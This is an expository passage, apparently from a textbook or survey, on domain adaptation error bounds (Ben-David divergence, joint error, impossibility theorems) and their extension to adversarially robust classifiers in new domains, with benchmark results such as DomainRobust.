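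## How domain adaptation theory bounds error in a new domain

The joint error comes from an older theory about applying models to new data when there is no attacker. For example, a company might train a spam filter on mail from its current users and then install it for a new user who receives different mail. The current users' labelled mail is the source domain, and the new user's unlabelled mail is the target domain. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses data from both domains to build a classifier for the target. Most of its theory starts from a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*.

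### The bound and its proof

Take a problem with two labels and a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate classifiers. Write $R^S(f)$ and $R^T(f)$ for the error rates of $f$ on the source and the target. Write $R^S(f,f')$ for the share of source inputs on which $f$ and $f'$ give different answers, and $R^T(f,f')$ for the same share on the target. Then every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R^T(f)\;\le\;R^S(f)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda .$$

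Here $\lambda$ is the joint error, the lowest value of $R^S(f^*)+R^T(f^*)$ that any single classifier $f^*$ in the class can reach. The domain divergence is

$$d(S,T)=2\max_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\big|R^S(f,f')-R^T(f,f')\big| .$$

Any two classifiers disagree on some region of inputs. The set of all such regions is the symmetric-difference class, usually written $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, where $\mathcal H$ is the class of classifiers. For example, two thresholds on a line disagree exactly on the interval between them, so the symmetric-difference class of thresholds consists of intervals. The divergence is twice the largest difference, over all regions in $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, between the share of source inputs and the share of target inputs that fall inside the region.

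The proof uses the triangle inequality for disagreements. If $f$ is wrong on an input, then either $f^*$ is wrong there too or the two disagree. Taking $f^*$ to be the classifier that attains the joint error,

$$\begin{aligned}
R^T(f)&\le R^T(f^*)+R^T(f,f^*)\\
&\le R^T(f^*)+R^S(f,f^*)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)\\
&\le R^T(f^*)+R^S(f)+R^S(f^*)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)\\
&=R^S(f)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda .
\end{aligned}$$

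The second line replaces a disagreement rate on the target with the same rate on the source, and the definition of the divergence limits how far apart the two rates can be. Because $f^*$ is unknown, the divergence has to cover every pair of classifiers in the class. The third line uses the triangle inequality again, this time on the source.

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 0.05, half the divergence is 0.30 and the joint error is 0.10. The bound on the target error is then $0.05+0.30+0.10=0.45$. The true error may be much lower, but the bound only guarantees an error slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing at random between two classes.

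A simpler bound would use the total variation distance, which compares the two distributions on every region of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues argue against it because finite samples cannot estimate it for arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences that cannot affect the error of any classifier in the class. A smaller class lowers the divergence, but it can raise the joint error. If the class contains only "always yes" and "always no", the divergence is zero for any two domains. But if half the inputs in each domain have the label "yes", both classifiers have an error of 1/2 in each domain, which gives a joint error of 1.

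### Measuring the divergence

The divergence depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it. Mark every source input 0 and every target input 1, and train a classifier from the symmetric-difference class to tell them apart. If the samples are equally large, the class contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, and $e$ is the lowest error rate that any of them reaches on this task, then on those samples

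$$\tfrac12\,\hat d(S,T)=1-2e .$$

The value of 0.30 in the example above corresponds to a domain classifier that is wrong 35% of the time. If no domain classifier can do better than chance, $e$ is 0.5 and the divergence is zero.

If a domain classifier makes no errors, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is at least 1, which any error rate satisfies. This happens easily. Suppose the source and target photographs are alike except that the target camera prints the date in a corner. A classifier that looks only at the corner separates the domains perfectly. An animal classifier that ignores the corner has the same error rate on both, but the bound is still at least 1 if the class also contains classifiers that read the corner. Heavy fog or blur is probably as easy to recognise as a date, yet the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier still classified most of the shifted images correctly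 without an attack.

An estimate of the divergence can also be too low, because finding the domain classifier with the fewest errors is computationally hard, even for linear classifiers. If training finds a worse one, the domains look more alike than they are. A domain classifier with 35% error therefore shows only that half the divergence is at least 0.30 on those samples.

The step from samples to whole domains costs more still. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension $v$, the full theorem adds

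$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the right-hand side, and then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using linear classifiers to decide from the 1,600 most frequent words and word pairs whether a review was positive. They had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. For $v=1{,}601$ and $m=5{,}000$, the extra term is about 9.7, when an error rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews from each domain.

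They therefore used the theory to compare domains rather than to compute a guarantee. With clothing reviews as the target, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish them from reviews of each other product type. Classifiers trained on the product types that were easier to distinguish from clothing had higher error on clothing reviews, as the theory suggests. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2.

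A related bound covers training on a mixture of labelled source and target data. For numbers close to those of the review task, it predicts that someone with more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews should ignore the source reviews, no matter how many there are, because the bias they add outweighs the benefit of more data.

### The joint error and invariant features

Ben-David and colleagues left the joint error out of their estimates for the reviews. They argued that one classifier probably works for every product if it gives positive words positive weights and negative words negative weights. That is a reasonable judgement about language, but they could not confirm it from unlabelled reviews. The joint error includes the error of $f^*$ on the target, so measuring it requires target labels, and anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt a source classifier. In *DART*, Wang,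 Hazimeh and colleagues (2024) extend the bound to adversarial attacks and note that papers on domain adaptation typically assume that the joint error is small.

This assumption becomes riskier once training changes the features. The classifier is again $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ is a feature extractor and $g$ is a top classifier. A widely used method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), trains $g$ to predict the labels of source inputs from their features, and a separate domain classifier to predict from the same features which domain an input came from. It trains $h$ to make the labels easy to predict and the domain hard to predict. Features with nearly the same distribution in both domains are called domain-invariant. If we apply the bound to the features instead of the raw inputs, this training lowers the source error and the divergence, but the joint error now depends on $h$.

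*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes the resulting trade-off. Suppose that $g$ can be any function of the features. When $h$ discards information, fewer classifiers of the input remain available. The divergence is a maximum over these classifiers, so it can only fall or stay the same, while the joint error is a minimum over them, so it can only rise or stay the same. In the extreme case, $h$ gives every input the same features, and the divergence is zero because the features no longer distinguish the domains. The trainer would notice this because the classifier would also do badly on the source.

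*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a failure that the trainer would not notice. Source inputs are uniform on $[-1,0]$ and target inputs are uniform on $[1,2]$. In both domains, the label is 1 for inputs between $-1/2$ and $3/2$, and 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 on exactly this interval makes no errors in either domain, so the joint error for the class of intervals is zero.

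Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains become uniform on $[0,1]$, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But source features have label 1 above 1/2, while target features have label 1 below 1/2. Because the labels are reversed, any classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to 1, so a classifier with no errors on the source is wrong on the entire target.

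A different feature extractor also aligns the domains exactly. It still adds 1 to each source input but maps each target input $x$ to $2-x$, which shifts and reverses the target interval. In both domains, an input then has label 1 when its feature is above 1/2.

| Features | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, answer 1 above $-1/2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
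| Both domains shifted onto $[0,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source shifted, target reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound equals 1 in the first two rows because the shift lowers the divergence and raises the joint error by the same amount. Only the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled data. Compared with a simple classifier trained on the source alone, the shift doubles the target error, while the reversal reduces it to zero. Every quantity measurable without target labels is the same in the last two rows.

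The original problem also satisfies covariate shift, the assumption that a given input has the same probability of each label in both domains. The shifted features violate this assumption, because a feature value of 0.7 has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Covariate shift can therefore hold for the inputs but fail for the features.

### When exact alignment forces errors

In some problems, no invariant features can give low error in both domains, because the domains have different proportions of each label. Any classifier built on features with exactly the same distribution in both domains answers "yes" equally often in both. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 50% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs. The classifier's share of "yes" answers must differ from these two figures by at least 40 percentage points in total, so its two error rates add up to at least 40%.

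Zhao and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers partial alignment:

$$R^S(f)+R^T(f)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2 ,$$

provided that the difference in brackets is not negative. The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is a measure of how different two distributions are, running from 0 to 1. The first distance compares the labels in the two domains and the second compares the features. With exact alignment and label shares of 50% and 90%, this gives only about 7%, so the direct count is much stronger in that case. For the intervals above, both arguments give a lower limit of zero, because half the labels are 1 in each domain, although the two error rates actually add up to 1. Equal label shares are therefore no protection against a bad alignment.

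*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that learn invariant features and minimise source error are "fundamentally flawed" when the proportion of each label differs between the two domains. Some later versions of DANN reweight the training examples to reduce this mismatch.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to transfer between three digit image datasets, MNIST, USPS and Street View House Numbers, in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the lower bound, but DANN could also have lowered target accuracy by matching the wrong digits with each other, and the curves do not separate the two causes.

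Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved a lower bound on the target error itself. For each feature value $z$, let $y_S(z)$ and $y_T(z)$ be the probability of label 1 in the source and in the target. Let $G$ be the average of $|y_S(z)-y_T(z)|$ over the source features, and let $D=\int|p_S(z)-p_T(z)|\,dz$ measure the difference between the two feature distributions. Then

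$$R^T(f)\;\ge\;G-R^S(f)-D .$$

This holds because $f$ cannot match both labelling rules on source features where the rules differ, so its errors against the two rules on the source features add up to at least $G$. Its error against the source rule is $R^S(f)$, so its error against the target rule is at least $G-R^S(f)$. Moving from source features to target features changes the error against the target rule by at most $D$.

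A matching upper bound, $R^T(f)\le G+R^S(f)+D$, also holds. With a source error of 0.02, a $D$ of 0.05 and a $G$ of 0.60, the target error is between 0.53 and 0.67. If training lowers $R^S$ and $D$ to zero, the target error is exactly $G$, which the training objective does not include.

Mehra and colleagues illustrated this with clusters of points in the plane and a feature extractor that projects them onto a line. In the first case, the projection with the best value of the training objective gives no target errors. In the second, the inputs and source labels are the same but the target labels are swapped, so training picks the same projection and every target answer is wrong. In the third, two projections tie for the best value of the objective, but one has a low target error and the other a high one. Which one the method finds could then depend on the random starting point of the training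 run.

### The impossibility theorems

These failures concern methods that align features, so a different method might avoid them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked what any method at all can guarantee with labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions:

- The domain divergence is small.
- The joint error is small.
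- Covariate shift holds.

By the original bound, a small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for adaptation to succeed. The theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. Whichever one is dropped, for any tolerance $\epsilon>0$ there are a labelled source distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which every method can fail. For any method and any sample size, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and keeps the other quantity below $\epsilon$, but gives the method a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

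When the divergence is small and covariate shift holds, the theorem covers any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. Its proof interleaves the two domains. Suppose the source inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998. The class consists of thresholds that output 1 for inputs below some cut-off. Any interval contains almost the same number of odd and even numbers, so half the divergence is 0.001. Covariate shift holds however the even numbers are labelled, because no number occurs in both domains.

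In one possible target every even number has label 0, and in another every even number has label 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Any classifier's error rates on the two targets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. If the target labels are all 1, the joint error is 0.999, and a learner that follows the source labels is wrong on every target input. The original bound gives $0+0.001+0.999=1$, which equals that learner's actual error.

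The theorem for a small joint error with covariate shift applies to thresholds, linear classifiers and other classes with a similar structure. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, while the target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. If every target label is 1, the classifier "always 1" has an error of 10% on the source and zero on the target. If every target label is 0, a classifier that predicts 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it has an error of 5% on the source and zero on the target. The joint error is at most 10% in both cases, and narrowing the two intervals makes it arbitrarily small. Half the divergence is 0.95. Covariate shift still holds if the source and target inputs above 0.95 are interleaved, like the odd and even numbers, so that no input occurs in both domains.

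The same construction shows how reweighting can fail. This popular method gives more weight to source examples in regions where target inputs are common. Here it relies on the labels of source examples above 0.95 and learns to answer 1, so its target error approaches zero if the target labels are 1 and 100% if they are 0. Ordinary training on the source picks the cut-off at 0.85 and answers 0 on the target, which gives the opposite results, and there is no way to tell from the data which method to use.

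### Assumptions that do give guarantees

The theorems allow labels to change abruptly from one input to the next, which is why, in the example with odd and even numbers, the labels of the odd numbers carry no information about those of the even ones. The example is artificial, but Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that even in realistic problems the same input rarely occurs in both the source and target samples, so no data can contradict the assumption of covariate shift. Useful guarantees need some reason to think that the labels of source inputs also apply to target inputs that are similar but not identical.

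Kernel methods fit functions whose complexity is limited by a measure of similarity between inputs. With the usual smooth choices of this measure, the functions cannot change arbitrarily between neighbouring points. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) proves a guarantee for these methods under covariate shift. In one standard setting, $n$ labelled source examples are about as useful as $n/B$ from the target, where $B$ measures the size of the shift. The proposed algorithm achieves this without knowing $B$ or the target distribution, and even a method that knows both cannot achieve a better rate. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) proves that, for models with a fixed set of parameters, the excess error of a method based on reweighting shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

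No amount of source data helps if the target inputs lie where the source has no similar examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, includes a proposition that two target problems can differ only outside the region the source covers, in which case no learner that has only source labels can guarantee a low error on both. It presents testable learning, the accept-or-decline approach described earlier, as one recent response.

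Unlabelled target data provably help in some settings. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But it also identified settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, and the number of labelled source examples depends only on the VC dimension, as in ordinary learning.

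Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume a known probability distribution over possible combinations of source, target and labelling rule, and measure a learner by its average target error instead of its worst case. Suppose that in problems like the one with odd and even numbers, the even numbers all have label 0 in 99% of cases and all have label 1 in the rest. A learner that always answers 0 for them then has an average error of 1%, although its worst-case error is still 100%. If the two labellings are equally likely, no learner has an average error below 50%. Dong and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about the target labels that remains after seeing the data puts a lower limit on every learner's error. The result depends on the assumed probabilities, which are hard to check for a domain nobody has labelled.

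### Bounds that include the joint error

Zhang and Harada (2019), in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to make the joint error part of what training minimises. Let $y_S$ and $y_T$ be the correct labelling rules in the two domains. Adding and subtracting disagreement rates and applying the triangle inequality twice gives

$$R^T(f)\le R^S(f)+R^T(y_S,y_T)+R^S(y_S,y_T)+R^T(f,y_S)-R^S(f,y_T).$$

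If $f$ equals $y_S$, the right-hand side reduces to $R^T(y_S,y_T)$, the share of target inputs on which the two rules differ. For the shifted intervals, this is 1, which is correct. Because $y_T$ is unknown, Zhang and Harada take the worst case over a set of rules that probably contains it. For this set, they propose either rules that fit the source labels to a chosen degree or rules that partly fit both the source labels and pseudo-labels, which are the model's predictions on the target.

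If that set is too narrow, the bound can fail. For example, if we allow only rules that fit the source labels perfectly, only "1 above 1/2" remains on the shifted intervals. The bound for a classifier that follows this rule is zero, but its true target error is 1. If the set is unrestricted, the worst case is too large to be useful. The method beat its competitors on nearly all the digit transfers Zhang and Harada tried, which suggests that their choice of rules suits those datasets.

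Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, remove the joint error from the bound and state the missing assumption separately. For the trained classifier $f$ and any other classifier $c$, they define

$$\Delta(f,c)=R^T(f,c)-R^S(f,c).$$

If $c$ were the correct labelling rule $y$, this would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. They therefore train a critic $c$ to agree with $f$ on the source and disagree with it on the target as much as possible. If $\Delta(f,y)\le\Delta(f,c)$, meaning that the true rule disagrees with $f$ no more than the critic does by this measure, then

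$$R^T(f)\le R^S(f)+\Delta(f,c).$$

The critic is a linear classifier on the network's features or output scores. Because $f$ is fixed, the bound does not have to cover every pair of classifiers. In the date-stamp example, suppose that the features record the stamp and that $f$ gives each label to half the images. A linear critic can agree with $f$ on the unstamped images and give all the stamped ones the same label, so it disagrees with $f$ on about half of the stamped images. The resulting limit on the target error is around 50% plus the source error, instead of at least 100%. With 5,000 held-out inputs from each domain and 99% confidence, the sampling term is about 0.05, compared with 9.7 for the original bound on the review task.

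Rosenfeld and Garg tested this on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. In the table, a prediction is valid if the true target error was no higher than predicted. The average gap is the mean difference between the predicted and true target error, in percentage points.

| Method | Valid, ordinary training | Average gap | Valid, domain-adversarial training | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
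| Average confidence | 12% | 10.6 | 2% | 10.8 |
| Thresholded confidence | 30% | 6.7 | 18% | 8.4 |
| Critic on output scores | 99% | 15.0 | 75% | 9.4 |
| Critic on all features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |

The two confidence methods estimate the error from how confident the network is on target inputs. Their estimates are closer to the true error on average than the critic's under ordinary training, but they usually underestimate it. The critic's predictions are nearly always valid under ordinary training, but they overestimate the error by 15 to 28 points on average.

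The lower figure of 75% is for networks trained with DANN or a similar method. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected a problem with these networks, because features that hide the domain also prevent the critic from behaving differently in the two domains. On the shifted intervals, every critic disagrees with $f$ equally often in both domains, so $\Delta(f,c)$ is zero and the bound misses the entire target error.

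### How often adaptation works

The impossibility theorems prove that every method fails on some problem, but they don't establish how common such problems are. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues themselves write that domain adaptation clearly "works in practice", and they see the challenge as finding assumptions that explain why. Rosenfeld and Garg similarly point out that nobody chose the true labelling rule to make a particular classifier fail. Classifiers score above 0% in new domains, which would be impossible if the true rule were the worst possible one.

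In experiments, the adaptation method often matters less than the network it starts from. *PAS* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons in which the best pre-trained networks, without any target data, did better than the best adaptation methods. Older adaptation methods did better than newer ones when they started from a modern pre-trained network, but no method was consistently best across benchmarks, and adaptation sometimes lowered accuracy. Without pre-training, none of the methods in one comparison did better than a network trained only on the labelled source data.

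A plausible explanation from the theory is that a network pre-trained on a large and varied collection of images may have features on which one simple classifier works in both domains, so the joint error is small from the start. Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that linear classifiers on such features can do well even after large shifts, and their tests used networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Their bound may be less reliable for networks without such pre-training.

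Labelling a small random sample of the target data gives a guarantee about the classifier's error there, with no assumption about how the domains are related. If 500 target inputs are drawn at random and labelled after the classifier is final, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, puts the measured error rate within about six percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only while the target domain stays the same.

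## Bounds for a new domain with an attacker in it

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues compares two distributions of inputs, and its proof holds whether the difference between them is accidental or deliberate. An attack turns one distribution into another, and *Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) therefore applied domain adaptation to adversarial examples, with clean images as the source domain and attacked images as the target domain. Later work studied attacks in a domain that was already new, where a model trained on labelled drawings, for example, has to classify attacked photographs.

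### Attacked images as a target domain

Let $\pi$ be an attack, such as PGD with fixed settings, and let $S_\pi$ be the distribution of images it produces from clean images in $S$. The original bound gives

$$R^{S_\pi}(f)\;\le\;R^S(f)+\tfrac12\,d(S,S_\pi)+\lambda .$$

Bashivan and colleagues apply this to a network's features and train the network to lower the first two terms. As in DANN, the feature extractor is trained to produce features that a domain classifier can't identify as coming from one domain or the other, here clean or attacked images. Unlike in DANN, the labels are known in both domains, because altering an image leaves its correct label unchanged. The domain classifier can therefore compare attacked cats with clean cats, which prevents training from aligning the features of cats in one domain with those of ships in the other.

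With those labels, one can also measure the error on attacked images directly, so the inequality is more useful as a training objective than as a guarantee. Bashivan and colleagues argue that it is a better objective than the one used in adversarial training, because an imperfect search finds only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, whereas their method lowers an upper bound. They expect this to help against unseen attacks. But the inequality bounds only the error on images that $\pi$ produces, so the adversarial risk can be higher than the bound if $\pi$ misses the worst points in the attack set.

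Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that this happened. Their best network classified 59.4% of images correctly under PGD and 37.3% under AutoAttack. The same architecture with ordinary adversarial training scored 40.1% and 36.1%, so the best network lost nearly all of its advantage under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. Both attacks search the same kind of ball, but the best network's error is 22 percentage points higher on the target domain that AutoAttack creates, so even an exact bound for the PGD domain would be far too low for the AutoAttack domain.

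The divergence can still give some indication of how much an attack will raise the error. Bashivan and colleagues trained a domain classifier on one PGD attack, then used it to estimate the divergence for other attack types and radii. The estimates closely tracked the gap between clean and attacked error. However, none of those attacks tried to evade the domain classifier. The classifier is in effect a detector, so it needs the same adaptive tests as other detectors. Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee against untested or future attacks.

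### The worst domain an attacker can make

A bound that covers an attacker has to hold for every distribution the attacker could produce. Wang and colleagues proved one in their work on domain adaptation under attack. Take $n$ source examples and $n$ target examples, and let $\tilde T$ be any sample made by replacing each target input $x_i$ with a member of its attack set $A(x_i)$ and keeping the label. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every two-label classifier $f$ in the class satisfies

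$$R^T_A(f)\;\le\;\hat R^S(f)+\max_{\tilde T}\Big[d(S,\tilde T)+2\lambda(S,\tilde T)\Big]+\epsilon_n .$$

The source term $\hat R^S(f)$ is the error on clean source examples. Robustness on the source does not appear in the bound at all.

The divergence $d(S,\tilde T)$ measures how well classifiers in the class can distinguish source inputs from attacked target inputs. Because of the maximum, the attacker may alter the target inputs to make them as easy to distinguish from source inputs as possible, even if this causes no classification errors. The joint error $\lambda(S,\tilde T)$ now counts errors on the attacked target inputs. The classifier that attains it may differ for each $\tilde T$, so this term can be small even if no single classifier withstands every attack.

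The sampling term $\epsilon_n$ is of order $\sqrt{(v\log n+\log(1/\delta))/n}$, where $v$ is the larger of the VC dimension and the adversarial VC dimension, a version that accounts for the attacker's changes.

The bound follows almost directly from the older one. The adversarial error on the target sample equals the largest ordinary error over all possible $\tilde T$. Applying the original bound to each $\tilde T$ gives

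$$\max_{\tilde T}R^{\tilde T}(f)\;\le\;\hat R^S(f)+\max_{\tilde T}\Big[\tfrac12\,d(S,\tilde T)+\lambda(S,\tilde T)\Big],$$

and the sampling term covers the step from the sample to the whole target domain. This version has half the divergence and half the joint error of the published theorem. Wang and colleagues bound the two terms separately and then merge the two maxima, and the merging doubles both terms.

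In the previous section's example, the source error was 0.05, half the divergence was 0.30 and the joint error was 0.10, which gave an original bound of 0.45. The doubling raises this to $0.05+0.60+0.20=0.85$ in the published bound, before the attacker changes anything. The published bound can be below 1 only if the best domain classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time on the worst attacked sample. This condition is hard to meet, since the detector of Kaul and colleagues distinguished clean from attacked images with 97.5% accuracy on one attack. If the class is rich enough to contain such a detector, half the divergence would be about 0.95 on that attack alone.

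*TAROT* (2025) proves a bound with a narrower divergence, defined as the maximum amount by which another classifier can disagree with the trained classifier $f$ more on attacked target inputs than on clean source inputs. As in the critic method of Rosenfeld and Garg, $f$ is fixed, so the maximum is taken over single classifiers instead of pairs.

*On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer* (2023) examines what makes the problem harder than ordinary domain adaptation. It traces the difficulty to a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels. The class here consists of the regions where two classifiers disagree, with altered inputs taken into account. The paper also bounds a model's ordinary accuracy on a target domain in terms of its adversarial accuracy on the source. Such a link must exist in the simple case where every target input is a source input altered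 within the attack set, with its label unchanged, because the ordinary target error then cannot exceed the adversarial source error.

### Pseudo-labels in place of the joint error

Source labels are enough to compute the source term in Wang and colleagues' bound, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, although both the search for attacked inputs and the training of the domain classifier may fall short of the maximum. The joint error requires target labels. Wang and colleagues first replace the ideal classifier in it with the classifier they are training. Since the ideal one is at least as good, this gives

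$$R^T_A(f)\;\le\;3\hat R^S(f)+\max_{\tilde T}\Big[d(S,\tilde T)+2R^{\tilde T}(f)\Big]+\epsilon_n .$$

This inequality guarantees nothing, because it would hold for any classifier, however bad. The largest value of $R^{\tilde T}(f)$ is the adversarial error on the target sample, so the right-hand side contains twice the quantity it is meant to bound.

The inequality does suggest what to train on. Wang and colleagues replace the unknown target labels with pseudo-labels and minimise

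$$\hat R^S(f)+\max_{\tilde x_i\in A(x_i)}\Big[a\,\Omega(S,\tilde T)+b\,\frac1n\sum_i\ell(f(\tilde x_i),\hat y_i)\Big].$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the pseudo-label of the clean target image $x_i$, $\Omega$ measures how well a domain classifier separates the two sets of features, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The attack during training therefore makes target images recognisable as target images and moves the network away from the pseudo-labels. An ordinary DANN network supplies the initial pseudo-labels. The network being trained replaces the current labeller whenever it becomes the more accurate of the two on the target.

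### Tests on 46 pairs of domains

Wang and colleagues also built DomainRobust, a set of tests with 46 pairs of source and target domains: 20 from five collections of digits, 12 from OfficeHome (everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs), 12 from PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and two from VisDA (computer-generated and real images). The team trained 11 methods on every pair with up to 20 random settings each and repeated everything three times, for a total of 29,700 models. The main attack set was the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on the target, averaged over pairs.

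| Method | Digits | OfficeHome | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANN, no defence | 53.4% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, source only | 61.7% | 29.9% | 47.0% | 28.5% |
| Adversarial training, pseudo-labelled target | 68.6% | 39.8% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| TRADES, pseudo-labelled target | 69.4% | 40.6% | 71.1% | 69.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, clean source | 74.4% | 39.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% |
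| Wang and colleagues, attacked source | 73.9% | 41.6% | 72.2% | 70.6% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network when its outputs differ between a clean image and its altered version. The two pseudo-label baselines label the target images once with DANN, then train on those images as if the labels were correct.

On VisDA, the method of Wang and colleagues reaches 71.3% accuracy, compared with 28.5% for adversarial training on source data. The simplest pseudo-label baseline reaches 69.6%, achieving 41 of the 43 points gained. For the transfer from computer-generated to real images, the baseline and the clean-source variant tie at 57.5%. On OfficeHome, the best variant is one point ahead of the best baseline. The advantage is largest on digits, at five points.

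On VisDA, the attack accounts for little of the accuracy that source-only training loses. A network adversarially trained on computer-generated images classified 19.0% of real images correctly when they were clean and 17.2% under attack. Training with unlabelled images from the target domain recovers much of the lost clean accuracy. DANN, which uses such images, classified 67.4% of the clean real images correctly without a defence.

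Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their objective on three pairs, again with AutoAttack:

| Training | House numbers to MNIST | Synthetic digits to MNIST-M | Photographs to sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, clean source | 98.2% | 66.5% | 79.5% |
| Without the domain term | 90.8% | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Without the pseudo-label term | 81.2% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Pseudo-labels never updated | 85.1% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
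| TRADES with updated pseudo-labels | 96.6% | 63.1% | 76.1% |

MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits on backgrounds from colour photographs. Both terms help on all three pairs, as the theory suggests. However, TRADES training with updated pseudo-labels uses no divergence between source and attacked target, and it still comes within four points of the full method on every pair. Good pseudo-labels seem to matter more than the term from domain adaptation theory.

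The bound also omits source robustness, and the effect shows in the results on VisDA. The clean-source variant scored 71.7% under PGD on target images but only 38.6% on source images. Attacking the source images during training raised the source score to 64.3% and lowered target accuracy by less than a point. The attacked-source variant is therefore the better choice for a model that must work in both domains, although this doesn't follow from the bound.

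The results also depended on labelled target data. Wang and colleagues set aside a labelled fifth of the target images (a tenth for VisDA) and used it to choose settings and to decide when to stop training and when to update the pseudo-labels. They describe the results as an upper limit on what the methods could achieve without target labels. They also ran some tests at a radius of 8/255, where their method usually scored highest. One exception was the shift from photographs to paintings, where it scored 28.1% under PGD, compared with 29.7% for TRADES with pseudo-labels.

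### A frozen teacher

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, split the task into two stages. They first train an ordinary domain adaptation model without any defence and freeze it as the teacher. They then train a second network, the student, to match the teacher's output on each clean target image, whether the student is given that image or an attacked version of it. They call this method DART, which is also the name of Wang and colleagues' method.

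Their bound follows from the fact that if the student $f$ is wrong, then either it disagrees with the teacher $t$ or the teacher is wrong too. With $\tilde x$ as the attacked version of $x$ and $R^{\tilde T}$ as the error on attacked target images,

$$R^{\tilde T}(f)+R^T(f)\;\le\;\Pr[f(\tilde x)\neq t(x)]+\Pr[f(x)\neq t(x)]+2R^T(t).$$

Both disagreement terms can be estimated from unlabelled target images. Measuring the teacher's error requires labels, so Huang and colleagues limit it with the original domain adaptation bound. This reintroduces the joint error, which they treat as small.

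Huang and colleagues designed the method around a claimed conflict between adversarial training and adaptation. The usual approach trains one network and penalises it when $f(\tilde x)$ differs from $f(x)$. The corresponding bound is $\Pr[f(\tilde x)\neq f(x)]+2R^T(f)$, and they describe an "irreconcilable entanglement" between its two terms, since lowering one may raise the other. The bound doesn't imply that the terms must conflict, because a classifier that is right everywhere in each attack set makes both zero.

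Training may lower clean accuracy, though, because without target labels a network can reduce the disagreement by changing its prediction on the clean image to match a wrong one on the attacked image. A frozen teacher prevents this because its predictions don't change. On Office-31, a collection of images of office objects, adding adversarial training to an adaptation method called CDAN lowered clean accuracy from 88.2% to 69.9%, while using the frozen teacher kept it at 88.0%. The drop was much smaller with UPA, an adaptation method based on pseudo-labels, from 88.4% to 86.6%. Wang and colleagues trained for clean accuracy and robustness at once, and their networks were more accurate than undefended DANN on clean digits and clean PACS images. The loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from some training methods rather than from the problem itself.

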